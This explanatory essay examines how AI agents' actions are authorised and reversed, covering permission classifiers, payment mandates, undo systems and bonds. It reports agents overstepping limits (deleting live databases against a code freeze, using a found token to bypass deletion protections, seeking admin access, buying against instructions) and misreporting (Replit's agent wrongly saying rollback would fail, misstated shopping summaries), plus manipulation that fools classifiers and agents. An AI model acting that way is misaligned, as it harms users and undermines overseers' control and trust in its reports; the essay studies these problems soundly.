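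The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve a command. It also removes the results of earlier commands because they can contain hostile text. This makes the classifier harder to fool but can hide information it needs. If an agent booking travel issued a command containing only a flight code, the classifier couldn't tell that the flight left on Saturday, because the date was in the search results.

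### Consent or a prediction of it

The classifier can approve an action based on what the user has already said, or on a guess about what the user would say if asked. If the user's words cover the action, the user has consented and the classifier has only checked that. Even an accurate guess is not consent, and Tang and colleagues' ledger of permissions excludes it.

Anthropic instructs the classifier to take the stricter reading and treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the running job with the most similar name, the classifier should block the cancellation, because the job might belong to someone else. In one incident at Anthropic, an employee asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control. The classifier detected the mismatch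 and blocked the attempt.

The classifier sometimes misses actions it should block. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed code changes) as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. In other cases, the user had approved something similar earlier. Anthropic says the classifier finds "approval-shaped evidence" without checking whether the user agreed to an action with such large effects. Anthropic has tried rewording the instructions, but every fix so far has done more harm than good. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent stress test of an early version on deliberately ambiguous requests, found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported.

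Whether a classifier can judge the flight booking depends largely on how specific the user was. "Friday, at most $300" rules out a Saturday flight, and a classifier that knows the date can detect the mismatch. But if the user asked for "a cheap flight on Friday" and the agent picked one that leaves at 5 a.m. and stops twice, the request doesn't settle whether that is acceptable, so any approval is a guess about the user's tastes.

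The argument that choosing auto mode means consenting to the guesses too is fairly convincing for someone who switched it on deliberately, but weaker for people who never picked a mode and got this one by default. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most of Anthropic's Claude Code plans on August 14, 2026, and in October the company said it would extend the default to most Claude apps. Even a deliberate choice leaves open how far the permission reaches, as with the order to book two weeks in Bora Bora.

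A better argument for the classifier is that a tired person's approval doesn't mean much either. In Anthropic's experiment, 910 people approved a clearly dangerous command. They all formally consented, but it would be strange to conclude that they wanted it to run.

When something goes wrong, a provider can hold users responsible for actions they approved, perhaps unfairly, but it shouldn't hold them responsible for actions its own classifier approved. An agent that acts on the classifier's prediction acts without the user's specific consent, so it would need some way to compensate for harm to count as an act-and-compensate design. Anthropic's announcement doesn't offer one. Anthropic warns that the classifier doesn't eliminate risk and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

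### What the classifier never approves, and when it asks

For some actions, the user's consent makes no difference either. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve data exfiltration, which means sending code or secrets to an outside destination. Organisations can add their own absolute prohibitions. A user who wants to send the data anyway has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. This is a weak form of inalienability, much like JPMorgan's rule against shopping agents. Similarly, AARP reports that OpenAI trained an earlier ChatGPT agent to refuse bank transfers.

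A clear instruction overrides most of the classifier's other rules. There are more than twenty by default, against actions such as mass deletion, switching off security logs and running code from unknown sources.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval, or shuts down if it is running unattended.

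OpenAI's reviewer for Codex works similarly. Of the 720 requests in the snapshot, it approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found a safer alternative for 4 of the denied requests and stopped to ask the user about the other 3, which reduced the number of user prompts from 720 to 3.

Each of those 3 prompts is probably worth far more than a routine one. If half the actions that reach the user this way are mistakes, e rises from 2% to 50%, and asking about an action that would lose $300 if wrong saves $20.40 on average, even if the user catches only 13.6% of errors. The user may also read more carefully because they have seen so few prompts that day.

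Users are asked only about blocked actions, so if the classifier wrongly allows something, nobody finds out until the damage is done. Trębacz and colleagues report that their own testers found ways to mislead OpenAI's reviewer into approving commands, and they warn against treating it as a guarantee.

### Fewer and larger questions

People reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them for a whole piece of work, compared with 3% of single permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users scrutinise plans more closely.

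That is plausible, since a plan is in ordinary language and arrives before any work has gone into it. But a plan also gives the user more to object to. If users rejected each step of a plan independently, at the same 3% rate as a single prompt, they would reject a 16-step plan 1 − 0.97¹⁶ of the time, which is also 39%. Many rejections may also have nothing to do with danger, because a user can turn down a safe plan in favor of another way of doing the job. A better test would be to plant a dangerous step in a plan and count how many people catch it.

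Even on this sceptical reading, plans are better because they give the user the same number of chances to object with one interruption instead of sixteen, and less reason to switch the prompts off. An agent that must ask should therefore combine small questions into larger ones where it can.

An agent may still need to ask questions after the user approves a plan. If the plan is "Find a Friday flight under $300 and book it", the agent can still pick Saturday while carrying it out. For a purchase like this, two questions would probably be enough: one about the plan, if the trip is complicated enough to need it, and one just before payment that shows the day, time and price in large type. The agent can do the searches and clicks in between without asking the user.

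Providers have also started to let agents decide the larger questions. Mawer (2026), in *Claude Approvals*, describes a new Anthropic agent that can approve whole pull requests under a policy that the customer writes. Mawer likes the idea but objects to the permissive starter policy, which doesn't protect the files that control how a team's agents behave. His rule is that a classifier may add human reviewers to a change but never remove them. That seems sensible, because if people do pay more attention to large questions, removing human reviewers from those questions loses the most scrutiny.

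## Permission given in advance: mandates and spending limits

A user can also approve a whole class of purchases in advance, such as any Friday flight for up to $300. The agent can then buy a cheap seat that appears at 3 a.m. without waking the user. But the airline and the card company didn't see the user give that approval, so they need a record of it that they can check for themselves.

A mandate is meant to be that record. In the simplest case, the user's phone signs it with a secret key. Anyone who has the matching public key can then confirm that this phone signed the mandate and that nobody has changed it since. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent both define mandates for shopping agents, and other companies are free to use either.

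### AP2 when the user is present

Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association. The alliance is now using AP2 and work from Mastercard as a starting point for its own payment specifications.

The first version of AP2 had three mandates, including an "intent mandate" for the user's rules about price, timing and the item, according to *Agents of Commerce*. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, has two. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the *checkout mandate* shows the merchant that the agent may buy the items, and the *payment mandate* shows the companies handling the money that the agent may pay for them. Each has a closed form, for one exact purchase, and an open form, which sets limits for a purchase the agent hasn't found yet.

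If the user is there to approve the flight, the agent needs only closed mandates:

1. The agent finds a flight. The airline builds a cart (Friday, 9 a.m., $280) and signs it.
2. The agent drafts both mandates. Each contains a hash of the signed cart, a short code that would come out differently if anyone changed the date or the price.
3. A separate approval screen shows the user what the mandates contain. The user approves with a fingerprint or something similar, and the screen signs both mandates.
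4. The user's digital wallet, or whichever service holds the card, checks the payment mandate and releases a token to pay for this cart.
5. The airline checks that the checkout mandate matches its cart and takes the payment. Signed receipts go back to the agent.

Because both mandates contain the same hash, nobody can use the approval of a $280 cart to pay for a $400 one. AP2 also forbids a language model from running the approval screen. Otherwise, an agent that had mixed up the dates could show the user "Friday" above a Saturday booking.

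The payment mandate can also go to the card network. The merchant's side can add a separate signal to the transaction to show the network and the user's bank that an agent is involved, but this is optional, so the bank may see what looks like an ordinary charge.

This is still an approval prompt, with much better paperwork. A user who overlooks "Saturday" has now signed proof of agreeing to it.

### AP2 when the user is away

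Open mandates let an agent make a purchase at 3 a.m., when the user isn't there to approve it. Beforehand, the agent states its interpretation of the request, and the user approves a set of limits on the same kind of screen. The open mandates include the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them, and AP2 recommends that they expire as soon as the task allows. When the agent finds a suitable flight, it signs the closed mandates itself and presents them with the open ones. The airline then checks the cart against the user's limits on what to buy, and the wallet checks the payment against the spending limits.

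Much depends on which limits a mandate can express. Version 0.2 has built-in limits for merchants, item IDs and quantities, price range, card, payment dates, how often the agent may reuse the mandate, and total spending.

A mandate can easily express "at most $300" but not "Friday", because its date limit governs when the agent pays, not when the plane leaves. A Saturday flight bought on Wednesday would pass. The mandate could instead list the IDs of acceptable flights, if the airline gives each dated flight its own ID, but then the agent has to search before the user leaves. One of AP2's examples has the same problem. The user wants two concert tickets for at most $1,000 and adds "make sure we're close to the main stage", which no built-in limit can express except as a list of particular seats.

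AP2 lets others define new limits, so airlines could agree on one for departure dates and another for destinations. Any company that doesn't recognise a limit must treat it as failed. The airline can then return an error that brings the user back to approve the exact cart. This seems like the right default, since it prevents a purchase from going through when a limit hasn't been checked.

### Verifiable Intent's chain of credentials

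*Verifiable Intent*, a draft specification that Mastercard developed with Google and published in March 2026, has two modes much like AP2's. In *immediate* mode, the user confirms the final cart and the agent only forwards the approval. In *autonomous* mode, the user sets limits and the agent chooses within them. Mastercard's example is a request for a racket and balls for under $300 from Tennis Warehouse.

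Each mode relies on a chain of signed credentials, two in immediate mode and three in autonomous mode:

| Credential | Who signs it | What it contains | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identity | Credential provider | The user's email, the card's last four digits, the public key of the user's device | About a year |
| 2. Immediate mode | User's device | The final cart and payment | About 15 minutes |
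| 2. Autonomous mode | User's device | The limits and the agent's public key | 24 hours to 30 days |
| 3. Autonomous mode only | Agent | The final cart and payment, in separate parts | About 5 minutes |

If the agent books a $280 flight in autonomous mode, the payment network can trace the authority for the payment back to the credential provider. The agent signed the payment with its key, the user's device identified that key when it signed the limits, and the credential provider vouched for the device. A rogue agent that copied the user's limits couldn't spend under them because it wouldn't have the right key.

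The airline receives the final cart. The network receives the amount, the card and a transaction ID, and doesn't have to be told where the user is flying. The transaction ID is the hash of the cart, so the two sides can show later that their records are for the same purchase.

That is good for privacy, but it also means the network can see a $280 payment to an approved airline and not whether the ticket is for Friday or Saturday. Mastercard's announcement, *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026), says the parties can check the transaction details when they need to resolve a dispute. AP2 splits its records similarly. Its documentation says an automatic way to retrieve the checkout mandate would be very useful, but leaves the details out of the current version.

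Fourez also asks how anyone can know that an agent is doing "exactly what we asked — and nothing more", and mentions buying an item in the right size. Under the specification, software enforces the amount and the merchant when the agent buys, but size, like product name, brand and colour, is a descriptive field that only provides context. A mandate could still specify the size if the shop gives each size its own ID and the user approves that ID. The specification doesn't guarantee "exactly what we asked" for descriptive details that the IDs don't capture.

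### Checking the agent, or just capping the card

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, from October 2025, lets a merchant's server confirm that a message comes from a particular agent, according to *Protocol Deep Dive*, but doesn't carry the terms the user authorised. It would help an airline tell a genuine travel agent from a malicious bot, but it wouldn't stop the genuine agent from booking Saturday. McConvey (2026) reports in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* that Visa and Mastercard are also working with the payments company Ant International to make the various agent protocols compatible.

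A capped virtual card is simpler. The user gives the agent a separate card number with a $300 limit, and the issuer declines anything above it. Some issuers can also restrict the number to one merchant or close it after one purchase. The airline doesn't have to adopt a new protocol, and the cap holds even if someone hijacks the agent. But the card keeps no record of what the money was for.

A cap on each charge does not limit total spending. If the payment page freezes and the agent tries again, it could buy two $290 tickets under a $300 limit per charge, whereas a $300 limit on the total would stop the second purchase. AP2 has separate limits for single charges and for the total. Under AP2, agents also should not approve another purchase under the same open mandate until a receipt shows that the earlier attempt failed. Ordinary code, not the language model, should enforce this rule.

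### Within the limits and still wrong

Suppose the user says, "Fly me to London Heathrow on Friday for at most $300," and signs an open mandate that names one travel site and a maximum of $300. The agent buys a $290 ticket to Stansted, on the other side of London. The purchase still passes every check, because the agent used the named site, the price is under the limit, the agent's key is the right one and the hashes match.

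The mandate proves that the purchase fell within the limits, but not that the user wanted it, because the word "Heathrow" appears nowhere in the signed record. It may appear in the provider's chat log, which the airline and the bank don't have. The signed record may even weaken the user's case in a dispute, because AP2 is designed for merchants to use checkout mandates as evidence, and this one shows that the travel site sold exactly what an authorised agent ordered.

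In one of AP2's models, the user signs the mandate with their own credential. In another, the provider shows the user an approval screen and then signs with the provider's key, so other companies have to trust that the provider obtained consent. That trust may be reasonable for an airline deciding whether to accept an order, but the provider's signature is weaker evidence if the user later accuses the provider of never having asked.

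A mandate can also fail because the instruction is ambiguous. On Monday, December 7, the user asks for a flight "next Friday", meaning December 11, and the agent takes it to mean December 18. AP2 requires the agent to repeat the request back, but that helps only if the agent makes it more specific. If the screen shows only "next Friday, up to $300", the user approves one date and the agent books the other, whereas "Friday, December 18" would give the user a chance to catch the mistake. If the signed limits cover only the site and the price, both flights fall within them, so no one can tell from the signature whose reading was right.

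Some disputes arise from gaps in the records rather than from loose limits. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel imagines a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway, using account access the user approved weeks earlier. The shop has a valid order, the payment service has a charge, and the provider has the instruction not to buy. All three records may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task.

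AP2 should handle this case better than an old login, because the shop would need a checkout mandate and the user never signed one for the shirt. But the user might have an open mandate left over from another task, say for clothes under $30 from the same shop, and AP2 leaves the agent to decide which of its open mandates applies to a purchase. Short expiry times would help. Luitel also wants the provider to turn each request into explicit limits ("no purchase", in this case) that the user approves before the agent starts. A US Senate bill from July 2026, the AI AGENT Act, would generally require agents like this to keep real-time records of what they do for users, though Luitel notes that it doesn't expressly require a chain of evidence across companies.

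An attacker can exploit the same gap without forging anything. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) analyses version 0.2 of AP2 and concludes that valid signatures don't ensure that a purchase reflects the user's intent if someone has manipulated what the agent saw beforehand. For example, a dishonest listing might persuade the agent that Stansted is the most convenient airport for Heathrow. The researchers built their own test system because they found no complete public deployment of AP2 to study. AP2's designers accept much of this. They assume that nobody can fully prevent such manipulation, treat every agent as a potential attacker, and rely on the limits to contain the damage, so that a $300 limit caps the loss at $300.

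Banks often can't see what a shopper authorised an agent to do, even when they can see what it spent. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports this problem from a banking conference in November. EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, is working on a way to share information about what shoppers authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

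AP2 and Verifiable Intent include neither refunds nor escrow, and both leave dispute resolution to others. Card rules, contracts and the law have to determine who bears the loss on the Stansted ticket.

### How well agents keep to a budget

Externally enforced limits would matter less if agents reliably respected the limits in their instructions. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *ComboShoppingBench*, tested this at the Chinese retailer JD.com with 291 simulated shopping tasks. The agent had to assemble a set of items, such as a group meal or the parts for a computer, choose the best coupons and stay within a budget that included delivery. They built every task around a basket that met all the conditions, so a solution always existed.

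GPT-5.5 with extended reasoning, the best model overall, met the budget in 86.3% of tasks. With extended reasoning off, it did so in 61.9%. Across the 22 combinations of model and setting, the rate ranged from 53.6% to 87.3%.

These rates can include underspending as well as overspending, because some tasks gave a range or a target such as "around" a certain amount. Assembling a basket with five or six coupons is also harder than comparing one fare with $300, and newer models have come out since. Still, an agent that misses the budget about one time in seven shouldn't be the only thing enforcing it, especially when a few lines of code at the wallet can enforce it too.

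Errors that a spending limit can't catch are more worrying. GPT-5.5's baskets failed to match the request in 16.2% of tasks, as judged by another AI model, and missed the budget in 13.7%. The agent therefore met the budget with the wrong items in at least 2.5% of tasks, if every basket that missed the budget also failed to match the request, and at most 16.2%, if the two failures never coincided.

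GPT-5.5's summaries also left out or misstated at least one required price, discount or total in 9.6% of tasks. This supports AP2's rule that the approval screen must run on ordinary code, because an agent may describe its own basket wrongly.

### Narrow and broad mandates

A user who wants to close the gap can write a narrower mandate, at the price of more interruptions:

| What the agent may buy | When the user has to come back | What can still go wrong |
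|---|---|---|
| One flight at one fare | The fare rises or the seat sells out | The user approved the wrong flight |
| Any of five listed Friday flights, up to $300 | None of the five is available for $300 | The agent picks the least convenient of the five |
| Anything from one airline, up to $300 | The airline has nothing for $300 | Wrong day, wrong airport |
| Anything at all, up to $300 | Almost never | Any mistake that costs $300 or less |

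For the flight, the list of five is probably the best compromise. The user has to look at some flights before leaving, but the agent can still wait for a fare to drop overnight, and it can't book a Stansted flight if only Heathrow flights are on the list. This works because flights have dates and numbers, whereas it would be much harder to list every acceptable birthday present.

Lowering the spending cap is a less attractive way to make a broad mandate safe. Birch (2026) reports in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* that purchases through Meta's Muse averaged over $200, so a cap low enough to make mistakes trivial would probably block a lot of ordinary shopping.

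A single approval matters more when it covers repeat purchases. Suppose the user flies to London every month and signs a mandate for twelve payments of up to $300 each, or $3,600 in total. If reading a prompt takes $1 worth of attention, approving once instead of twelve times saves $11. But if the user doesn't notice that the mandate allows any airport, that mistake applies to all twelve flights. A user who reads the first receipt can cancel the rest, which is a good reason for AP2's advice that providers notify users of purchases and let them manage their active mandates.

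A broad mandate such as "anything up to $300" is closer to general permission to spend than to consent to a particular purchase at a price the user accepted. The user has formally authorised the flight to Stansted, the Saturday flight and many other purchases that nobody had in mind. If the provider then relies on that authorisation to refuse a refund, the user has had no real chance to say no to the purchase and gets no compensation afterwards.

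## Undoing an action instead of paying for it

If the airline cancels the Saturday ticket and refunds the full fare, it hardly matters whether the mandate allowed the purchase. Database researchers developed methods for organising reversals like this in the 1980s, and systems that let AI agents undo their actions still borrow heavily from those methods.

### Sagas

A database normally runs a job as a *transaction*, which either finishes completely or has no effect. To guarantee this, it usually locks the data the job uses until the job ends. This works for a job that takes milliseconds, but a job that waits for a customer to choose five flights could block other customers for hours. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting such a job into short transactions that each release their locks when they finish. The paper called this sequence a *saga*.

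Each step in a saga (T1, T2 and so on) has a compensating action (C1, C2 and so on) that reverses its effect. The system guarantees that either every step runs, or the first few run and their compensating actions then run in reverse order, as in T1, T2, C2, C1.

Suppose a user wants a flight and a hotel, and wants a friend to know when to expect them:

| Step | Action | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|
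| 1 | Pay $280 for the flight | Cancel the ticket |
| 2 | Reserve the hotel | Cancel the reservation |
| 3 | Email the friend | Send a correction |

The agent pays for the flight and then finds that the hotel is full. Step 2 never finished and step 3 never started, so the system only has to reverse step 1. The airline cancels the ticket but keeps its $40 fee. The saga can't recover this residual loss, so someone has to bear it.

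If the hotel allows free cancellation, the agent can often avoid the fee by reserving it first, because it would then have no flight to cancel if the hotel were full. If one hotel in twenty is full, this saves an average of $2 per trip. The agent could also try another hotel before cancelling the flight. Garcia-Molina and Salem likewise allow a saga to retry a failed step or try a substitute instead of going back to the start.

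A compensating action reverses the agent's own change without necessarily restoring the earlier state. Suppose the airline had sold 50 seats before the agent bought one, and nine other people have bought seats since, for a total of 60. Cancelling has to subtract one and leave 59, because resetting the count to 50 would also erase the other nine bookings.

Compensating actions can also fail. If the cancellation code has a bug, running it again will probably produce the same error, and the saga can then neither finish nor be undone. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest keeping a second version of the code or calling in a programmer, which they admit is not elegant.

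The biggest limitation of sagas for AI agents is that a saga only reverses its steps when something triggers it, such as a failure. If an agent books a trip for the wrong day, the airline still takes the payment, the hotel still confirms, and the saga completes successfully, so the booking stands unless somebody notices the mistake.

### From databases to AI agents

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, proposed that an agent act without advance approval, and that the user then look at the result and keep it or undo it. They argue that people often find it easier to judge a result than a proposed command. This is plausible, given how few of Anthropic's testers stopped a dangerous command, but Patil and colleagues do not report how many mistakes people catch this way or how often the undo works. They also concede that for some work, such as an audit report, it may be better to check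 the process.

GoEX keeps different records depending on what the agent is changing. For files, it saves earlier versions and can restore them. For databases, it offers two options. It can leave a transaction unfinished until the user accepts or rejects the result, which is reliable but may keep other users waiting. Or it can have the language model write a reversing command, which GoEX first tests on a small mock database.

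For outside services, GoEX keeps a table that pairs each action with its reverse. When the agent tries a new action, the model proposes a reverse, and GoEX records whether it worked. Patil and colleagues want to let the model "be wrong at most once", but even one mistake could be expensive if the action is a $280 booking. Developers who want more certainty can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to actions they know how to reverse.

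When an action can't be undone, GoEX limits the damage by restricting the agent's access. An agent asked to send a message on Slack, a workplace chat service, gets the user's Slack credentials but not their bank details. It could still message the wrong person.

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, add a way to hold back actions that nobody can reverse. Their system, also called Atomix, sits between the agent and its tools. It records what the agent read, what each action affects and how to undo it. A developer labels each tool in advance, and the label determines what Atomix does:

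- Reversible actions, such as reserving a flight, happen at once. If the task fails, Atomix cancels them in reverse order.
- Actions that can easily wait, such as some file edits, take effect only when the task succeeds.
- Irreversible actions, such as sending an email, also wait until the task succeeds. Atomix first makes sure that no earlier work on the same booking is still unfinished.

In the trip example, the friend wouldn't get an email until the agent had both the flight and the hotel. Atomix handles the $40 fee no better than a saga does. It reports leftover effects like this to whoever runs the system.

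Mohammadi and colleagues tested the holding mechanism with 500 emails that should never have gone out, because another step had failed or timed out, for instance. They compared several methods on the same emails:

| Method | Emails that got out, of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga | 400 |
| Restoring a saved state and trying again | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the email tool mislabelled | 300 |

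Every method also delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out, so Atomix didn't stop the bad emails by blocking everything. Two other established methods also stopped all the bad emails, but they needed more code for each tool. The last row shows that, in practice, the protection depends on how accurate the labels are.

Atomix's advantage in recovering from faults is less clear. The researchers gave GPT-4.1, now an old model, 30 simulated retail tasks and set a deliberately harsh 30% chance of each tool call going wrong. With Atomix, the agent finished 17 tasks without leaving unwanted changes behind. Restoring a saved state and trying again worked almost as well, with 16 tasks, while sagas and five other approaches managed at most two. Atomix clearly helped when agents interfered with each other. In 100 runs where four agents worked on the same orders, some cancelling them and others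 changing the address, it let no conflicting changes through, compared with about five per run without protection.

Similar tools exist for ordinary software. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern* recommends recording how to undo each step as the job proceeds, and notes that some reversals can run in parallel. Restate, a platform for running long jobs, also uses the example of a trip with a full hotel, and warns that compensating actions must be safe to repeat. If the connection drops just after the agent cancels a ticket, the agent may send the cancellation again, and the repeat shouldn't cancel anything else.

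None of these tools can detect that the user wanted Friday. Mohammadi and colleagues leave that judgement to an optional check just before Atomix makes everything final. A developer could use it to compare the date on the ticket with the date in the request, or to ask the user.

### Holding an action so that the user can cancel it

Atomix releases an email when the software is ready. A provider can instead hold an email, payment or deletion for a fixed time, tell the user, and go ahead unless the user cancels. This falls between asking permission and paying compensation afterwards, because the user can stop the action but doesn't have to approve it.

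A cancellation window differs from a permission prompt mainly in that the agent makes the booking if the user doesn't respond, whereas an unanswered prompt means it doesn't book.

The earlier formula for when to ask needs two more quantities: the chance *w* that the user looks before the window closes, and the average cost *d* of waiting. The user spends attention only when they look, so a window is worth having when

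e × w × q × L > d + w × c.

The prompt saved the careful user $5.40 in expected loss and cost $1 in attention. If this user looks before the window closes half the time, the window prevents $2.70 of expected loss and costs $0.50 in attention, so it is worthwhile if waiting costs less than $2.20. If the user looks in time only one time in ten, waiting must cost less than $0.44. If the user never looks, the window adds the cost of waiting and prevents no loss.

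Holding an email for a minute does almost no harm, but if an agent waits a day to buy a flight, the fare may rise or the seat may sell out. A shorter window reduces that risk but is easier to miss. If the agent finds a good fare at 3 a.m. and gives the user ten minutes to object, the user will probably sleep through it. A user who gets a dozen of these notices a day may also stop reading them, just as people stop reading permission prompts.

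Some services treat silence as a refusal. Restate describes booking systems that reserve something, wait for a confirmation, and usually cancel the reservation if none comes. A user who misses the message loses the seat but keeps the $280. This is an ask-permission design in which the service holds the seat while the agent asks.

Undo windows probably work better for deletions than for purchases. When an agent deletes a database, the hosting company can make the data disappear immediately but keep a copy for 48 hours. The owner can notice the deletion without reading a notice, because the application stops working. But if an agent books a flight for Saturday instead of Friday, the mistake doesn't cause any trouble until the user turns up at the airport on Friday. The hosting company has to use some storage for the copy, and keeping it is a drawback for anyone who deleted the data to protect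 their privacy. The window also doesn't help much with old records that nobody will open for months.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was trying out Replit's AI coding agent. The agent deleted his live database even though he had declared a code freeze, which prohibited any changes. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

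Replit's agent told Lemkin that the rollback feature wouldn't work in this case. He tried it anyway, and LatestLY reproduces his post saying that it worked and he got the data back. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's account. A user in his position needs a recovery page that runs on ordinary code and lists what can be restored, for the same reason that AP2 keeps language models away from its approval screen.

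According to Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, a rollback affects the whole development environment, including edits, database changes and the conversation with the AI. A user who rolls back to Tuesday's version to rescue a database may therefore also lose good work done on Wednesday.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, offered Lemkin a refund, according to SFist (2025). He also announced changes that were mostly preventive: Replit would automatically separate test databases from live ones, add a mode in which the agent can plan but not act, and improve rollbacks.

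The second case happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use for reservations and payments. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, describes the incident. A coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, sent a single command to Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, and deleted the live database and the backups stored with it.

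Railway already had a 48-hour window for undoing deletions, but only for people who used its dashboard. The agent found an access token on disk and sent the command through Railway's API, where deletion took effect at once. Abdelwahab writes on Railway's blog that the agent "just skipped past" the company's protections. Atomix has the same weakness, since it can only hold or reverse actions that pass through it.

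Railway's staff had known about the difference. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on the company's help forum from about two weeks earlier, another customer asked for help after a deletion through the API. An employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. (Nothing in the thread suggests that an AI agent was involved.)

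PocketOS at first got a similar answer. Botcrawl reports that the company had to start from a three-month-old backup and piece together customer records from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware. So the deletion was "permanent" only in the sense that customers could not undo it themselves, and PocketOS got its data back only because Railway could still find a copy.

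Railway now delays deletions through the API by 48 hours too, but somebody still has to act in time. When shawn-gay reported an accidental deletion that May (*Postgres DB Recovery*, 2026), Railway's support bot replied that Railway had emailed a restoration link to the account. A customer whose account uses an old address that nobody checks could miss that email.

PocketOS got its data back, but that didn't undo the disruption. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports that it lasted more than 30 hours, during which some of PocketOS's clients effectively couldn't do business. No payment from Railway for the outage has come to light.

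Other victims have recovered less. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports a case from July 2026 in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and backups restored only part of the data. Nobody knows how typical these outcomes are. The security company Cyera has counted 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved, but cases that end in a quick restore are probably less likely to become public.

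### What no undo can reach

Some effects remain even when every compensating action works. The most obvious is that people still know what they have read. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest that a system can compensate for a mistaken letter by sending a second one to explain. A second letter works if the agent told a friend the wrong arrival time, but not if it leaked the friend's passport number.

Transfers to someone who won't cooperate are also hard to undo. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest telling the bank to stop payment on a mistaken cheque, but that works only until the recipient has the money. After that, someone has to persuade or force the recipient to return it. An airline with a refund policy will usually cooperate, but a scammer won't. *Bonded Recourse* excludes leaks and irreversible transfers from its scheme, even if the contract caps the payout.

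The hardest effects to trace occur when other people rely on what the agent did. Sagas release their locks early so that other work can proceed, but others can then act on a booking the agent later cancels. Atomix has the same problem with reservations, because the airline and its other customers can see them before the task is final. Suppose the agent takes the last seat on a flight and gives it up an hour later. Meanwhile, another traveller sees that the flight is full and pays $150 more to fly with a different airline. Cancelling the agent's booking puts the seat back on sale but doesn't return the $150, and neither the agent nor the airline is likely to know about this traveller.

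## Escrow and bonds posted before the agent acts

A provider can promise to cover whatever an undo can't recover, such as the airline's $40 cancellation fee, but the promise is worth little if the provider runs out of money or refuses the claim. Replit's chief executive offered Jason Lemkin a refund but was under no clear obligation to do so. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms from 2025 capped each company's liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. A provider can make its promise more credible by handing over money before the agent starts work.

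### Escrow for the fee, a bond for the damage

Escrow usually holds the price of the job. In an example from *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa, and €300 goes into escrow. The agency gets the money once its agent proves that it has booked all three nights and that the consulate has granted the visa. The family gets it back if the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass. Neither side can hold up the payment, because software releases it without further approval from them.

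A bond is a deposit meant to cover losses larger than the agent's fee. If an agent charges $15 and books a nonrefundable $280 ticket for the wrong day, refunding the fee still leaves the user $280 short. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) compares this deposit to the performance bonds that protect a building's owner if the contractor fails to finish the job.

Two recent systems keep the bond in a *smart contract*, a program that holds money and releases it when preset conditions are met. The program runs on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party can change. *The Agent Economy* (2026) describes such a program as the agreement, the escrow agent and the court in one, but it is much less suited to being the court because it can't verify facts such as whether a ticket was for Friday or Saturday. Someone has to enter that information, and that person may have a reason to lie.

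### Recourse repairs first and pays afterwards

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner built one of these systems, Recourse, and describe it in *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects*. It accepts only actions whose possible harm the parties can limit and measure in advance. In the main example, an agent works on a company's database:

1. Before the agent acts, the provider registers a contract. The agent may delete rows only in one named part of the database, and a snapshot (a saved copy) must be available for repairs. The contract also fixes the evidence, the deadlines and the payout, which depends on the rows lost and the minutes of downtime, up to $1,000. The provider locks up a $10,000 bond.
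2. The agent deletes some rows. Software records this in a signed receipt, along with hashes of the data before and after.
3. If the deletion was a mistake, Recourse restores the snapshot. Another receipt records what is still missing.
4. The customer claims for the remaining loss and posts a small bond. Anyone who thinks the claim is false can challenge it within a set period by posting a bond too.
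5. If nobody challenges the claim, the smart contract pays. If somebody does, or if the evidence is incomplete, an arbitrator can decide.

Suppose the contract sets compensation at $2 per lost row and $10 per minute of downtime. The agent wrongly deletes 400 rows, restoring the snapshot recovers 350, and the database is down for 20 minutes. The customer gets 50 × $2 + 20 × $10 = $300. Repairing the damage before the customer claims reduces the payout and lets the claim be based on a measured loss rather than an estimate.

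The agent may take another action only if

bond ≥ open exposure + largest payout.

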